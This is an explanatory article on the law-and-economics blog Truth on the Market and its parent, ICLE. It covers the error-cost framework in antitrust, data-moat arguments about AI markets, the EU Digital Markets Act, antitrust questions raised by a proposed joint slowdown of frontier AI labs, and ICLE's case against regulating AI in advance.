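# Truth on the Market: a law-and-economics blog and its case against heavy AI regulation

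## What the blog is and how its writers reason

Truth on the Market is an American blog on antitrust, regulation and the economics of business. It belongs to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre in Portland, Oregon. Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, restrains cartels, monopolies and mergers that weaken competition. The blog's regular writers generally think that courts and agencies are too quick to condemn business conduct they do not understand. They apply this view to artificial intelligence as well, arguing that governments should wait for evidence of harm before restraining AI firms. Their argument is based on a way of weighing legal mistakes that Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, developed for antitrust courts in 1984.

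### Origins

Five junior law professors and one anonymous contributor started the blog on 17 January 2006. *Law Profs Launch Business Blog* (Ambrogi, 2006) names the professors as Thom Lambert, Geoffrey Manne, Keith Sharfman, William Sjostrom and Joshua Wright. The tone was looser then, and *Hello World!* (Sjostrom, 2006) promised remarks on football, smoking bans and processed cheese alongside academic commentary on law, business and economics. The blog is named after a defence in American securities law. In fraud cases, a court may presume that an investor who relied on the share price also relied on a false statement. The company can respond with the "truth on the market" defence, arguing that the correct information had already reached the market by another route.

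Manne left Lewis & Clark Law School that same year to run an academic outreach programme in Microsoft's legal department, according to IE University's *Geoffrey A. Manne* profile. ICLE's *Geoffrey A. Manne* page states that he founded the centre in 2009 and has been its president since 2018. The blog is therefore about three years older than the centre, and the two seem to have grown together gradually. They were making joint announcements by September 2012, including one in Truth on the Market's *The Archives* about the coming nomination of Wright, then ICLE's research director, to the Federal Trade Commission. ICLE now lists blog posts as one of its publication types, under the label "TOTM", and its website has copies of posts going back to June 2006.

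ICLE's stated mission is to bring the methods of law and economics into public policy debates. It describes itself on its *About Us* page as independent and nonpartisan, with more than eighty academic affiliates. It declines government grants and contract research but takes money from companies that the blog writes about, including Google and Amazon.

### Who writes, and in whose name

Sixteen of the 21 regular writers on Truth on the Market's *Authors* page hold positions at ICLE. The other five work elsewhere. Alden Abbott and Satya Marar, for instance, are at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, and John Yun teaches law at the same university. The guest list is longer and more mixed. It now includes Lambert and Wright, two of the founders, as well as the economist Hal Singer and Steven Salop, a professor emeritus at Georgetown. Singer and Salop both favour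 stronger antitrust enforcement than ICLE does, yet ICLE counts them among its affiliates too, so an affiliation is poor evidence of a person's views.

Signed posts on Truth on the Market give their authors' opinions, and the blog describes its material as "the pure intellectual output of its author". The same is true of the regular columns, which include Daniel Gilman's roundup of news from the antitrust agencies and Eric Fruits's column on telecommunications. For symposia, the editors invite scholars with different views to write on one subject, such as a set of mergers between agricultural and biotechnology companies. The blog also publishes interviews, including one in May 2026 with Alvin Koh, the head of Singapore's competition authority, about digital markets and AI.

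ICLE's formal filings and white papers commit the organisation in a way that a blog post does not. When a government proposes a rule, ICLE's staff may submit comments in the organisation's name, as they did in 2026 on a Vietnamese decree about competition penalties and on a Californian bill about large platforms.

### The working vocabulary

Law and economics is the study of how legal rules affect incentives, costs and welfare. When a contract term looks unfair, for example, scholars in this field ask how sellers and buyers would change their behaviour if courts refused to enforce it, and who would be better off. Geoffrey Manne followed his father, Henry Manne, into the field. Henry was one of its founders and set up the first academic centre devoted to it in 1973.

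The blog's test for antitrust comes from the same tradition. Under the consumer welfare standard, a court judges conduct by its effect on consumers through price, output, quality and innovation, and a rival's losses count only if consumers lose too. The comments on California's Senate Bill 1074, reproduced in ICLE's *Spotlight* (2026), apply the test to "self-preferencing", in which a platform favours its own products. When a search engine displays a map among its results, independent map sites may lose visitors. ICLE regards that as ordinary competition unless users are worse off. It cited a field experiment in which Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay simulated removing Amazon's own-brand products. Consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers were willing to pay and what they did pay, fell by 5.5%.

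Rules also differ in timing. Ex ante regulation imposes duties, such as licences, audits and mandatory assessments, before anyone has shown harm. Ex post enforcement applies general law, such as antitrust, tort or consumer protection, to particular conduct that is allegedly harmful. A Brazilian bill of September 2025 takes the ex ante approach. It would let the country's competition authority designate large digital firms for up to ten years and place special obligations on them. ICLE advised Brazil to drop the idea and strengthen case-by-case enforcement, pointing to the authority's December 2025 settlements with Apple and Google under existing law. Brazil could then watch how advance rules worked in the countries that had adopted them first.

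### The error-cost framework

The preference for acting late and narrowly comes from the error-cost framework, which chooses legal rules by comparing the expected harm from wrongly forbidding good conduct with the expected harm from wrongly allowing bad conduct. Easterbrook set it out in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), starting from how little judges know. Antitrust law treats cooperation between businesses as suspect, yet every firm, joint venture and contract is a form of cooperation, and most of it is useful. Easterbrook doubted that twelve economists with all the data and an unlimited computer budget would agree on whether a given practice helped consumers, and a judge and jury will do worse.

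Mistakes are then unavoidable. They are either false positives, which forbid harmless or useful conduct, or false negatives, which allow harmful conduct. Easterbrook wanted the legal system to minimise the total cost of both kinds of error plus the cost of running the system, including trials, lawyers and uncertainty.

Leaving aside the running costs, the choice about a given practice comes down to one comparison. Let p be the probability that the practice is harmful, H the loss from allowing it if it is harmful, and B the loss from forbidding it if it is good. Allowing the practice has an expected cost of p × H. Forbidding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. A court should therefore forbid the practice only when

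p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose the probability p that a practice is harmful is 0.2, the possible harm H is 100 and the possible benefit B is 50. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from allowing the practice and 0.8 × 50 = 40 from forbidding it, so the court should allow it. Although the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, the practice is four times as likely to be good as bad. With the same H and B, a ban becomes the better choice once p passes one third.

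Easterbrook's own example assumed that courts are right most of the time. It concerned tying arrangements, in which a seller makes buyers of one product take another as well. If 5% of these arrangements are harmful and courts err in 10% of cases, then for every hundred arrangements, courts will condemn about 4.5 of the five harmful ones and 9.5 of the 95 good ones. Most of the firms that lose in court will therefore have done nothing wrong.

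Whether the framework favours defendants depends on the values put into it. Where nearly every instance of a practice is harmful, the inequality supports a flat ban, and Easterbrook endorsed the ban on "naked" price-fixing, in which rivals agree on prices without combining any of their operations. For everything else he argued that the law should lean towards leniency, partly because of the low p just described and partly because a more efficient way of doing business saves money on every unit produced, whereas monopoly harms the economy only through the sales that higher prices prevent. The second reason fits awkwardly with the consumer welfare standard, because buyers who go on paying the higher price are also worse off, and counting their loss makes H larger.

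The argument depends mostly on the claim that false negatives correct themselves sooner than false positives. Monopoly prices attract rivals, whose entry brings prices down, so the harm from a false negative fades. A false positive becomes a precedent that binds every other firm, and a Supreme Court decision does not expire on its own. McChesney (2010), in *Easterbrook on Errors*, extended the point to cartels, whose members gain by cheating on one another. This premise lowers H and raises B in the inequality.

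In place of open-ended trials Easterbrook proposed five filters, any of which could end a case early:

- whether the defendant has market power, the ability to raise prices profitably by a significant amount;
- whether the practice could enrich the defendant by harming consumers;
- whether firms in the industry use different methods, so that competition between the methods protects buyers;
- whether output or the defendant's market share fell after the practice began;
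- whether the plaintiff is a business rival, in which case the practice is often good for consumers.

Easterbrook illustrated the market-power filter with a lawsuit over the sales territories of GTE Sylvania's dealers. The case lasted more than a decade, even though the company sold about 5% of American television sets and had over a hundred rivals. The last of the five filters is the most contentious, because rivals are often the first to notice when a dominant firm shuts them out.

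### Innovation

Wright defended Easterbrook's premise on the blog two years before ICLE existed. In *Easterbrook on False Positives* (2007), he addressed the common charge that people who worry about false positives exaggerate how frequent and damaging they are. Manne and Wright then applied the framework to new products and business methods. In *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy* (2009), they restated the framework's two premises, that both kinds of error are inevitable and that only false negatives correct themselves.

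*Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* adds an argument about how experts react to novelty. Economists who meet an unfamiliar practice have tended to explain it as a monopolist's trick, and courts have been similarly hostile. Manne and Wright argued that later research almost always found a benefit the first observers had missed, and that the law caught up only some of the time. If so, an official's early estimate of p for an innovative practice will usually be too high. B is larger too, because a ban on something new also prevents whatever people would have built on it. Manne and Wright therefore preferred simple rules drawn from existing economic knowledge, and they proposed five, whereas many admirers of Easterbrook wanted a full case-by-case inquiry into most conduct.

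This part of the framework bears most directly on AI, where almost every practice is new. It is also open to abuse, since a harmful practice can be as new as a useful one. The historical pattern that Manne and Wright describe covers practices that economists eventually understood, and it doesn't show how often first suspicions proved right.

### Does monopoly correct itself?

The main objection is that market power can last. Easterbrook conceded that the long run "may be a long time coming", and described the purpose of antitrust as hastening it. How long it takes is a question of fact, and the answer varies by market and can change whether a court should forbid a practice. Suppose, in the example above, that the harmful practice costs consumers 10 a year, so that an H of 100 represents ten years of monopoly. If the monopoly lasts thirty years, H is 300, the expected cost of allowing the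 practice rises from 20 to 60, and the court should forbid it. Some of the conduct that reaches the courts also works by keeping rivals out, which prevents the entry that the premise relies on. And entry cannot repair irreversible harms, such as the catastrophes that some researchers fear from AI.

Some people close to the blog have criticised the premise. Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania and one of the blog's guest authors, accepts that error costs matter, but says in *Antitrust Error Costs* that Easterbrook used them to "rationalize an anti-enforcement bias", on the assumption that markets correct monopoly fairly quickly. Lambert, the co-founder, revisited the 1984 article in *The Limits of Antitrust in the 21st Century* (2020). Lambert concluded that the goal of minimising the combined costs of errors and decisions remained sound, but that the claim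 that false convictions are systematically worse than false acquittals was "questionable".

Defenders reply that even if monopolies erode slowly, bad precedents erode more slowly still and do damage in every industry they reach. Easterbrook's examples give this some support. Two rules that the Supreme Court had abandoned by 1984 had lasted ten and 37 years. If a mistaken ban prevents benefits worth 5 a year, B is 50 after ten years and 185 after 37. With p at 0.2, the harm from allowing the practice would have to exceed 740 to justify the ban in the 37-year case. Defenders also argue that p is low. ICLE's Californian comments cite a review by Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade, which found that firms that combine successive stages of production mostly do so for efficiency.

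The reply is strongest on p and weaker on duration, since a few overturned doctrines show that courts can be slow but not that markets are faster. A wrongful acquittal also sets a precedent, and other firms may copy the excused conduct. The Lafontaine and Slade review does not measure how long market power lasts. The case for leniency therefore needs evidence from each market about how easily rivals can enter and how soon they do.

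## Data, market power and antitrust in AI

How soon rivals can enter a market depends on what they need and who controls it. In AI, the argument has mostly been about data. According to the "data moat" theory, developers need data to train their models, the largest online platforms have the most, and rivals cannot replace it. On this theory, Google, Meta and Amazon will dominate AI, and each new user will widen their lead by supplying more data. If that is right, monopoly in AI will not correct itself quickly, and much of the case for leniency fails.

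Officials have acted on versions of the theory. In December 2020 the European Commission allowed Google to buy Fitbit, a maker of activity trackers, on condition that Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. In October 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that AI might "further lock in the market dominance" of large technology companies because they control both computing power and training data. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer's *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), an ICLE article, criticizes enforcers in both cases for going further than the evidence supported. Abbott returned to the subject in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), a blog post that draws on a law journal article written with Marar.

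### The data moat, premise by premise

Manne and Auer accept that models need data, but argue that each additional batch helps less than the last, so past some threshold having enough data matters more than having the most. They rely on a 2019 review by the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little evidence of economies of scale in digital data, and on their own survey of the literature. Careful selection can also matter more than volume. Someone who wants a model to draw a basketball, for example, may do better with a few well-chosen photographs than with a huge, cluttered collection. However, Tucker's review predates ChatGPT by three years, and diminishing returns reduce the value of a lead in data without eliminating it. Where customers can easily switch to the best model, a small edge in quality may still win a large share of sales.

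Both replies concede that the platforms hold enormous amounts of data, but argue that much of it is the wrong kind. A new travel agency would learn more from a booking site's records than from Google's broad profiles of its users. Abbott gives the AI examples of a legal assistant, which needs statutes, cases and a firm's own documents, and a factory system, which needs readings from the factory's machines. The argument works well for specialised products but is weaker for general-purpose chatbots, for which a record of what millions of people ask and how they react to the answers may be the right kind of data.

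Abbott argues that rivals can replace the platforms' data with open datasets, licensed collections or synthetic data, which a computer generates. Developers can also connect a model to an outside database that it searches when answering, or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one.

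Some of these substitutes depend on the leading firms. Someone has to pay to develop an open-weight model and then choose to give it away, and distillation requires access to a stronger model. In its 2026 comments to the American antitrust agencies, ICLE cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", the copying of their models' abilities without permission. ICLE presented this as useful cooperation that legal uncertainty was holding back. The cooperation may well be useful, but it would also restrict distillation, which is one of the reasons the market looks open in Abbott's account.

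The theory's conclusion that the platforms will dominate looked weakest in 2023. Meta had a vast store of real conversations and Google had led AI research for years, yet the first great success in generative AI came from OpenAI, then little known. Manne and Auer put ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at about 60%, while warning that reliable figures were hard to find. In April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard. The comparison favored OpenAI because Bard had opened only in March, with a waiting list. Manne and Auer also acknowledged that the platforms' existing services might become an advantage once AI firms had to make money and operate at scale. Google has since become one of the leading developers, which shows that a data-rich company can fall behind early and still compete.

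### What the cost and performance figures measure

Abbott's newer evidence comes from Stanford University's *2025 AI Index*, an annual survey of the field. The cost of running a system about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. On some benchmarks, the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Abbott argues that if data gave the leaders a decisive advantage, the gap should have widened or at least held steady.

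The cost figure is good news for companies that build products on existing models. But it tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, that of GPT-3.5, which was already behind the frontier by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The price of running older models can fall sharply even as the cost of training new frontier models rises, and Abbott acknowledges that frontier training still takes heavy investment.

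The gap between open and closed models is more directly relevant to market entry, and it has stayed small. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, estimated that open models lagged closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. This estimate measures time in one field, so it cannot be compared directly with the 1.70%, but both figures support the same conclusion.

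A short lag supports Abbott's claim that secrets and data do not protect a leader for long, but it doesn't show that followers hold down the leaders' prices. A rival that is always six months behind limits what anyone can charge for older abilities, while customers who need the newest ones still have only a few sellers to choose from. Meta published many of the strongest early open models, but it is one of the platforms that the theory is about, so its success isn't evidence of what a company without a platform's data can do.

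### Computing power, capital and distribution

Neither of Abbott's figures is much of a guide to the other things an AI company needs. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* (2026), a white paper on European regulation, lists four essential inputs: computing power, data, money and technical expertise. It acknowledges that a few providers control the cloud services on which developers train and run their models. The same large firms can also place their own AI in phones, browsers and office software, where users first encounter it.

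ICLE's main answer is that new firms have entered anyway. It argues that the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic would have been far less likely if the platforms could simply transfer their dominance to AI. Partnerships gave such entrants the computing power they lacked. This is a strong reply on data, but the partners are often the platforms themselves. ICLE's references include an April 2026 report that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and OpenAI's announcement of a partnership with Amazon. A new developer can apparently do without Google's data, but it is much less clear that one can reach the frontier without a large platform's money or computing power. A platform that finances a rival also has some influence over how hard that rival competes.

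Economies of scale could concentrate the market even if every input were for sale. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra set out this concern in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). A developer pays the large fixed cost of training a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, a firm with ten million customers must recover $100 from each, while one with a hundred million needs only $10. The larger firm can then charge less or spend more on its next model. Korinek and Vipra describe present competition as fierce but see a risk that a few firms will come to dominate the market.

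In the extreme case, AI would be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. At least four developers are near the frontier, which counts against that for now. ICLE adds that network effects are weaker in AI than on social media, because a chatbot's user gains little directly when others join. Even so, the market could still consist of only three or four firms, which can also keep prices high.

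Abbott responds that the high cost of training is not in itself a barrier to entry. Economists have long disagreed about what counts as one. George Stigler included only costs that newcomers bear and established firms do not. By that definition the cost of training is not a barrier, since OpenAI had to pay it too. Joe Bain included anything that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level without attracting rivals, and economies of scale can do that. How long high training costs keep entrants away matters more for weighing legal errors than whether those costs are called a barrier.

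In the post, Abbott still supports antitrust action against exclusive contracts that cut rivals off from critical inputs, purchases of promising young competitors, collusion and unjustified technical restrictions. Such action would address some of the worries about cloud services and distribution, if the agencies can prove harm in a particular case. In an October 2025 post, Abbott had criticised the "precautionary instinct" in competition policy, and a February 2025 post held up the Clinton administration's light regulation of the early internet as a model. Abbott admits that the comparison is imperfect, and it is awkward here because the lightly regulated internet also produced the platforms whose power is now in dispute.

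### Compulsory sharing and the Digital Markets Act

If data or anything else does protect the leading firms, a government could order them to share it. American law has a narrow doctrine of this kind for "essential facilities", inputs that rivals cannot do without and cannot reproduce. Abbott opposes extending it to AI. Raw data has little value until someone cleans, labels and organises it, and a company that must hand over the result has less reason to do the work. A court would also have to decide which datasets were essential, set a fair price and protect the privacy of the people in them. The objection about incentives is weaker for data that a firm would collect anyway as a by-product of its business, such as a search engine's records of which links people click.

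The European Union is trying the idea under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 regulation that places duties on very large platforms. The European Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for specific "core platform services", such as search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. It does not have to prove dominance or harm to competition, as it would in an antitrust case. In a proceeding against Google, the Commission is trying to make the company share anonymised search data on fair terms with rivals, including chatbots that offer search. It also wants outside AI services to have the same access to Android's features as Google's own.

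The DMA covers AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service. A standalone chatbot, however popular, is covered only if it fits one of the listed categories. In *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, Göhsl (2025) doubts that the law applies to many AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf, because their business models differ from those of older platforms. Other scholars think the existing category of virtual assistants is broad enough to cover them.

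Truth on the Market's *The DMA's AI Dilemma*, published in April 2026, starts by contrasting antitrust law, which is slow but has general standards that adapt to new conditions, with detailed regulation, which can act quickly but then go out of date. The DMA's drafters had in mind companies that run a marketplace and also sell in it, but an AI assistant might control what people see and buy without doing that. ICLE's white paper therefore opposes simply adding AI to the DMA's list of services while technology and business models are still changing. In a separate filing for the DMA review, ICLE argued that AI is too varied to treat as one service, since radiology tools do not compete with models that predict protein shapes.

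Supporters of early action start from the DMA's founding premise that a market may be beyond repair by the time an antitrust case ends. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against corporate concentration, called the European Commission's review of the law a missed opportunity. It wants the law to limit gatekeeper power in AI and cloud services before that power becomes entrenched. The Commission has so far chosen a middle course, concluding in its review that the law did not need amending yet. *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, noted that "targeted changes" to the duties of cloud providers may follow.

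ICLE's objection is persuasive against a single category for all AI, but less so against a rule for general-purpose assistants with very many users, which ICLE itself expects may become new gateways. The white paper also concedes that waiting too long could let such positions become entrenched. It argues that the integration of AI into existing platforms is no cause for alarm, partly on the grounds that DMA enforcement against Google is already dealing with the problem. Some of the openness that ICLE cites as a reason for restraint may therefore result from the advance rules it distrusts.

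### Cooperation between rivals

The blog's preference for leniency extends, within limits, to agreements between competitors. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked whether they should issue new guidance on such agreements. They had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. Abbott welcomed the inquiry in *Rethinking Competitor Collaboration in the AI Era* (2026). Abbott wrote that price-fixing and market division should remain illegal, but that collaboration in new industries often spreads risk and combines skills that no single firm has. The post focused mainly on building AI infrastructure, where joint projects add to output.

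ICLE asked the agencies to restore the old safe harbor for collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of the market, because firms that small can rarely raise prices for long. For joint research it proposed 25%, the threshold that the EU adopted in 2023. Companies left to themselves do too little research because some of the benefit goes to outsiders who copy or build on it. Partners that outgrew the limit would have two years to adjust, so that a venture would not lose its protection for succeeding. The safe harbors would not cover agreements that are illegal per se, which courts condemn without examining their effects.

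ICLE used AI safety to illustrate the harm caused by unclear law. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but only models already on the market. ICLE cited an article in Lawfare suggesting that fear of antitrust law may deter deeper cooperation on unreleased systems. But the proposed thresholds would do little for these companies. If ChatGPT's share is anywhere near the 60% that Manne and Auer reported, any partnership that includes OpenAI would have a share of that market far above 25%. The leading developers would depend on ICLE's other requests, including a safe harbor for sharing information on cyber threats and lenient treatment of open safety standards.

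### The request for a joint slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for industry-wide cooperation to slow AI development and asked the American government to mediate or "at least enable" talks between companies. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that within a week four subscribers had sued the companies on behalf of all paying users, arguing that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had refused to join, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that the plaintiffs' argument resembled his.

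AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the opposite side politically, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies to protect.

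A sincere concern for safety may not protect AI labs in court if they agree to pause development. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a promise between competitors to stop developing products looks like a restriction of output, which courts normally treat as illegal per se. Even if a court agreed to weigh benefits against harms, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. A pause would need features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defectors to work, but these are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

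Abbott's post and ICLE's filing both predate the September appeal, so this paragraph applies their reasoning and does not state the position of the blog or ICLE. On its face, that reasoning counts against an exemption. The safe harbors exclude agreements that are illegal per se, the companies' market shares are too large to qualify, and the collaboration Abbott defends expands output, while a pause reduces it.

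The error-cost framework gives a less certain answer. Suppose a joint pause has a 90% chance of merely delaying useful products, a loss of 100, and a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The expected loss from allowing it is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The expected loss from forbidding it is a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe, so a court minimising total error should allow the pause if that harm would exceed 900. The usual argument about which mistakes fade now also favours allowing the pause, since customers can recover from a delay but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. But the consumer welfare standard has no obvious place for harm to people who never bought the product. A follower of the blog's approach would have to decide whether minimising error or the consumer welfare standard comes first.

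The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. The Justice Department can give such guidance in a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, points out that the department quickly issued several to suppliers of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, these letters do not bind private plaintiffs and would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. A statute could prevent such a lawsuit. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from July, would exempt agreements to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI if their exclusive purpose is to reduce certain security risks. Felstead thinks the cleanest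 solution is a law that orders developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy.

Companies can also slow down separately, which the plaintiffs accept is lawful. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one developer stop on its own terms and resume if the others do not follow. This avoids a formal contract, but the developer could still be sued. The subscribers' complaint infers an agreement largely from public statements that four companies' leaders made on a single day, and announcing a pause and waiting for rivals to respond could create similar evidence.

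## The case against regulating AI in advance

Since 2023, ICLE has mostly opposed ex ante regulation of AI, a category that would include a law ordering developers to stop at a certain level of capability. Its argument has four premises: "AI" is too broad a category to regulate as one thing; existing law already covers most of the harm that AI can do; early rules are costly, hard to undo and favourable to incumbents; and governments that wait will know more. ICLE made an early version of the case in June 2023, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American federal agency. It developed the position in two 2025 filings to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), one in March and one later in the year.

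### Breadth and existing law

Easterbrook once remarked that a "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a "law of the horse". In its 2023 comments, ICLE applied the remark to AI, a term that covers language models, image generators, recommendation systems and much else. It called the mistake of governing them all together "regulatory overaggregation". Burglars and voyeurs can use cameras, but the law punishes burglary and secret filming without having a general code for cameras. In March 2025 ICLE added that officials should distinguish between harm from a system's own behaviour and harm from people who use it to break the law.

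This argument is persuasive against a statute that treats a spam filter like a chatbot, but less so against rules for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School proposed regulating the companies themselves, as American law does in finance and insurance. Legislators would still have to decide which companies to cover, but they would not need a definition that fits every kind of AI. The camera analogy also fits frontier models poorly. One model can write software, advise a patient and run an agent, so agencies that each oversee a single industry may all miss a flaw in the model itself.

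In its 2023 comments, ICLE also rejected the fear of superhuman AI as a basis for new rules. It described the systems of the time as "advanced prediction engines" that were nowhere near general intelligence. It conceded that progress might require another look, and progress since then has been fast enough to justify one.

In its second OSTP filing, ICLE supported its claim about existing law with cases that agencies had already brought. The FTC used Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected older applicants automatically. General laws can evidently be used against a company that lies about its AI or uses it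 to discriminate. But people made the harmful choice in both cases, so the cases are weaker evidence of how those laws would apply when an AI system does something nobody asked for.

Much of the same filing lists federal rules that fit AI badly because they were written for human operators. Pilots must hold medical certificates, and cars must have brakes that a foot can press. ICLE wants agencies to rewrite such rules because they hold back useful products. But laws against wrongdoing can also be written for human operators, and those laws can then fail to cover harm involving AI. ICLE also wants to relax part of the existing law it relies on. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and ICLE would let them meet that duty with standardised explanations even if nobody can fully interpret their model.

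### Early costs and the value of waiting

A rule that costs every company $1 million a year is a minor expense for a large developer but may put a small one out of business. In 2023 ICLE added that a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose the rule adds $2 to smaller rivals' cost per unit and 50 cents to the dominant firm's. If the rivals' costs set the market price, the dominant firm can charge up to $2 more and keep as much as $1.50 of it. ICLE therefore urged caution when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an AI regulator, though it did not accuse him of bad faith.

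This mechanism works only if the rule applies to small firms. A rule that covers only the largest developers raises incumbents' costs and doesn't affect newcomers until they grow. ICLE's largest cost estimate, more than $1 trillion over ten years, comes from a study of state privacy laws and is only an analogy for AI. AI may also make compliance cheaper. Writers at LawAI, a research institute, suggest that a law could be written to take effect only once software can determine whether a developer's model is covered, for at most $10,000 a check and with error rates of no more than 1%. They accept that automation would not remove other burdens, such as a compulsory delay before release.

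ICLE recommends strategic forbearance, which means deliberately delaying regulation so that later decisions can use better information. General law still applies in the meantime. The justification is "option value", the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the earlier error-cost example, allowing the practice had an expected cost of 20 and forbidding it 40. If the harm builds up at 10 a year, and regulators learn the truth after one year and act on it, waiting has a 0.2 chance of losing 10, an expected cost of 2. Waiting is far better than either alternative, provided that the harm arrives gradually and a year is long enough to detect it.

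ICLE's model for AI policy is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing safety rules for passengers on commercial spacecraft until it had evidence from real flights. ICLE credits this restraint with helping a large industry to grow. The FAA still licensed launches and investigated accidents, and operators had to disclose their safety records to passengers. A serious incident would also have ended the ban on new rules. An AI policy that copied the whole scheme would impose some duties in advance and allow new rules after a serious incident, but ICLE doesn't specify what kind of AI incident should count.

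Option value can also support restricting a technology early. ICLE cites a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on environmental preservation. If building a dam would permanently destroy a valley, delaying construction keeps both options open. The argument favours whichever course is easier to reverse, so it supports leaving AI alone only if a bad rule would be harder to undo than the harm it was meant to prevent. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, starts from the same uncertainty. It also warns against overregulation, but calls for governments to build institutions, legal powers and channels of information now, because these take years to create.

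### Preemption and other proposals

ICLE's main proposal in its second OSTP filing is that Congress preempt state law by barring states from regulating how companies design, develop, train and validate AI models. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety, and federal agencies could set performance standards in their own fields. ICLE argues that without preemption, a strict state can set the rule for everyone. A developer can't train a separate model for each state, whereas a pig farmer can raise some animals to California's standards and sell the rest elsewhere.

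ICLE took its preemption wording from the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. But airlines lost only economic regulation and kept a federal safety regulator that certifies pilots and aircraft. No federal agency certifies frontier models, so preemption could remove state rules before national rules existed. In March 2025 ICLE had paired preemption with minimum federal transparency standards, which would fill part of that gap. Broad wording could also block lawsuits that ICLE wants to preserve. A claim that a developer tested its model carelessly rests on general tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, but it is also "related to" how the company validated the model.

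A Carnegie Endowment study of earlier preemption laws (2025) found that differences between state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption. The industry must also form a truly national market in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. AI models probably meet that test better than most products. Marar, one of the blog's writers from outside ICLE, also prefers a federal baseline. But in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), Marar found that the White House's framework for a federal baseline lacked detail, and Congress had already refused to preempt the states.

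ICLE also makes two smaller proposals for federal rules. Agencies would include an innovation-impact assessment in their cost-benefit analysis, estimating how a rule would affect market entry, competition and America's position abroad. New AI rules would either have a sunset clause, so that they expire unless renewed, or be reviewed periodically. Sunset clauses weaken ICLE's case for delay, because a rule that expires is easier to undo.

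### The EU AI Act

ICLE and the blog have published little on the EU's AI Act, and their detailed criticism addressed drafts. In a blog post, *EU's Compromise AI Legislation Remains Fundamentally Flawed*, Barczentewicz (2022) argued that the draft covered virtually all software, including a spreadsheet macro that a school uses to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. Under the draft, the school would have needed a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, among other things. The final Act dropped the draft's list of techniques and defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce outputs. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act probably would not cover the macro.

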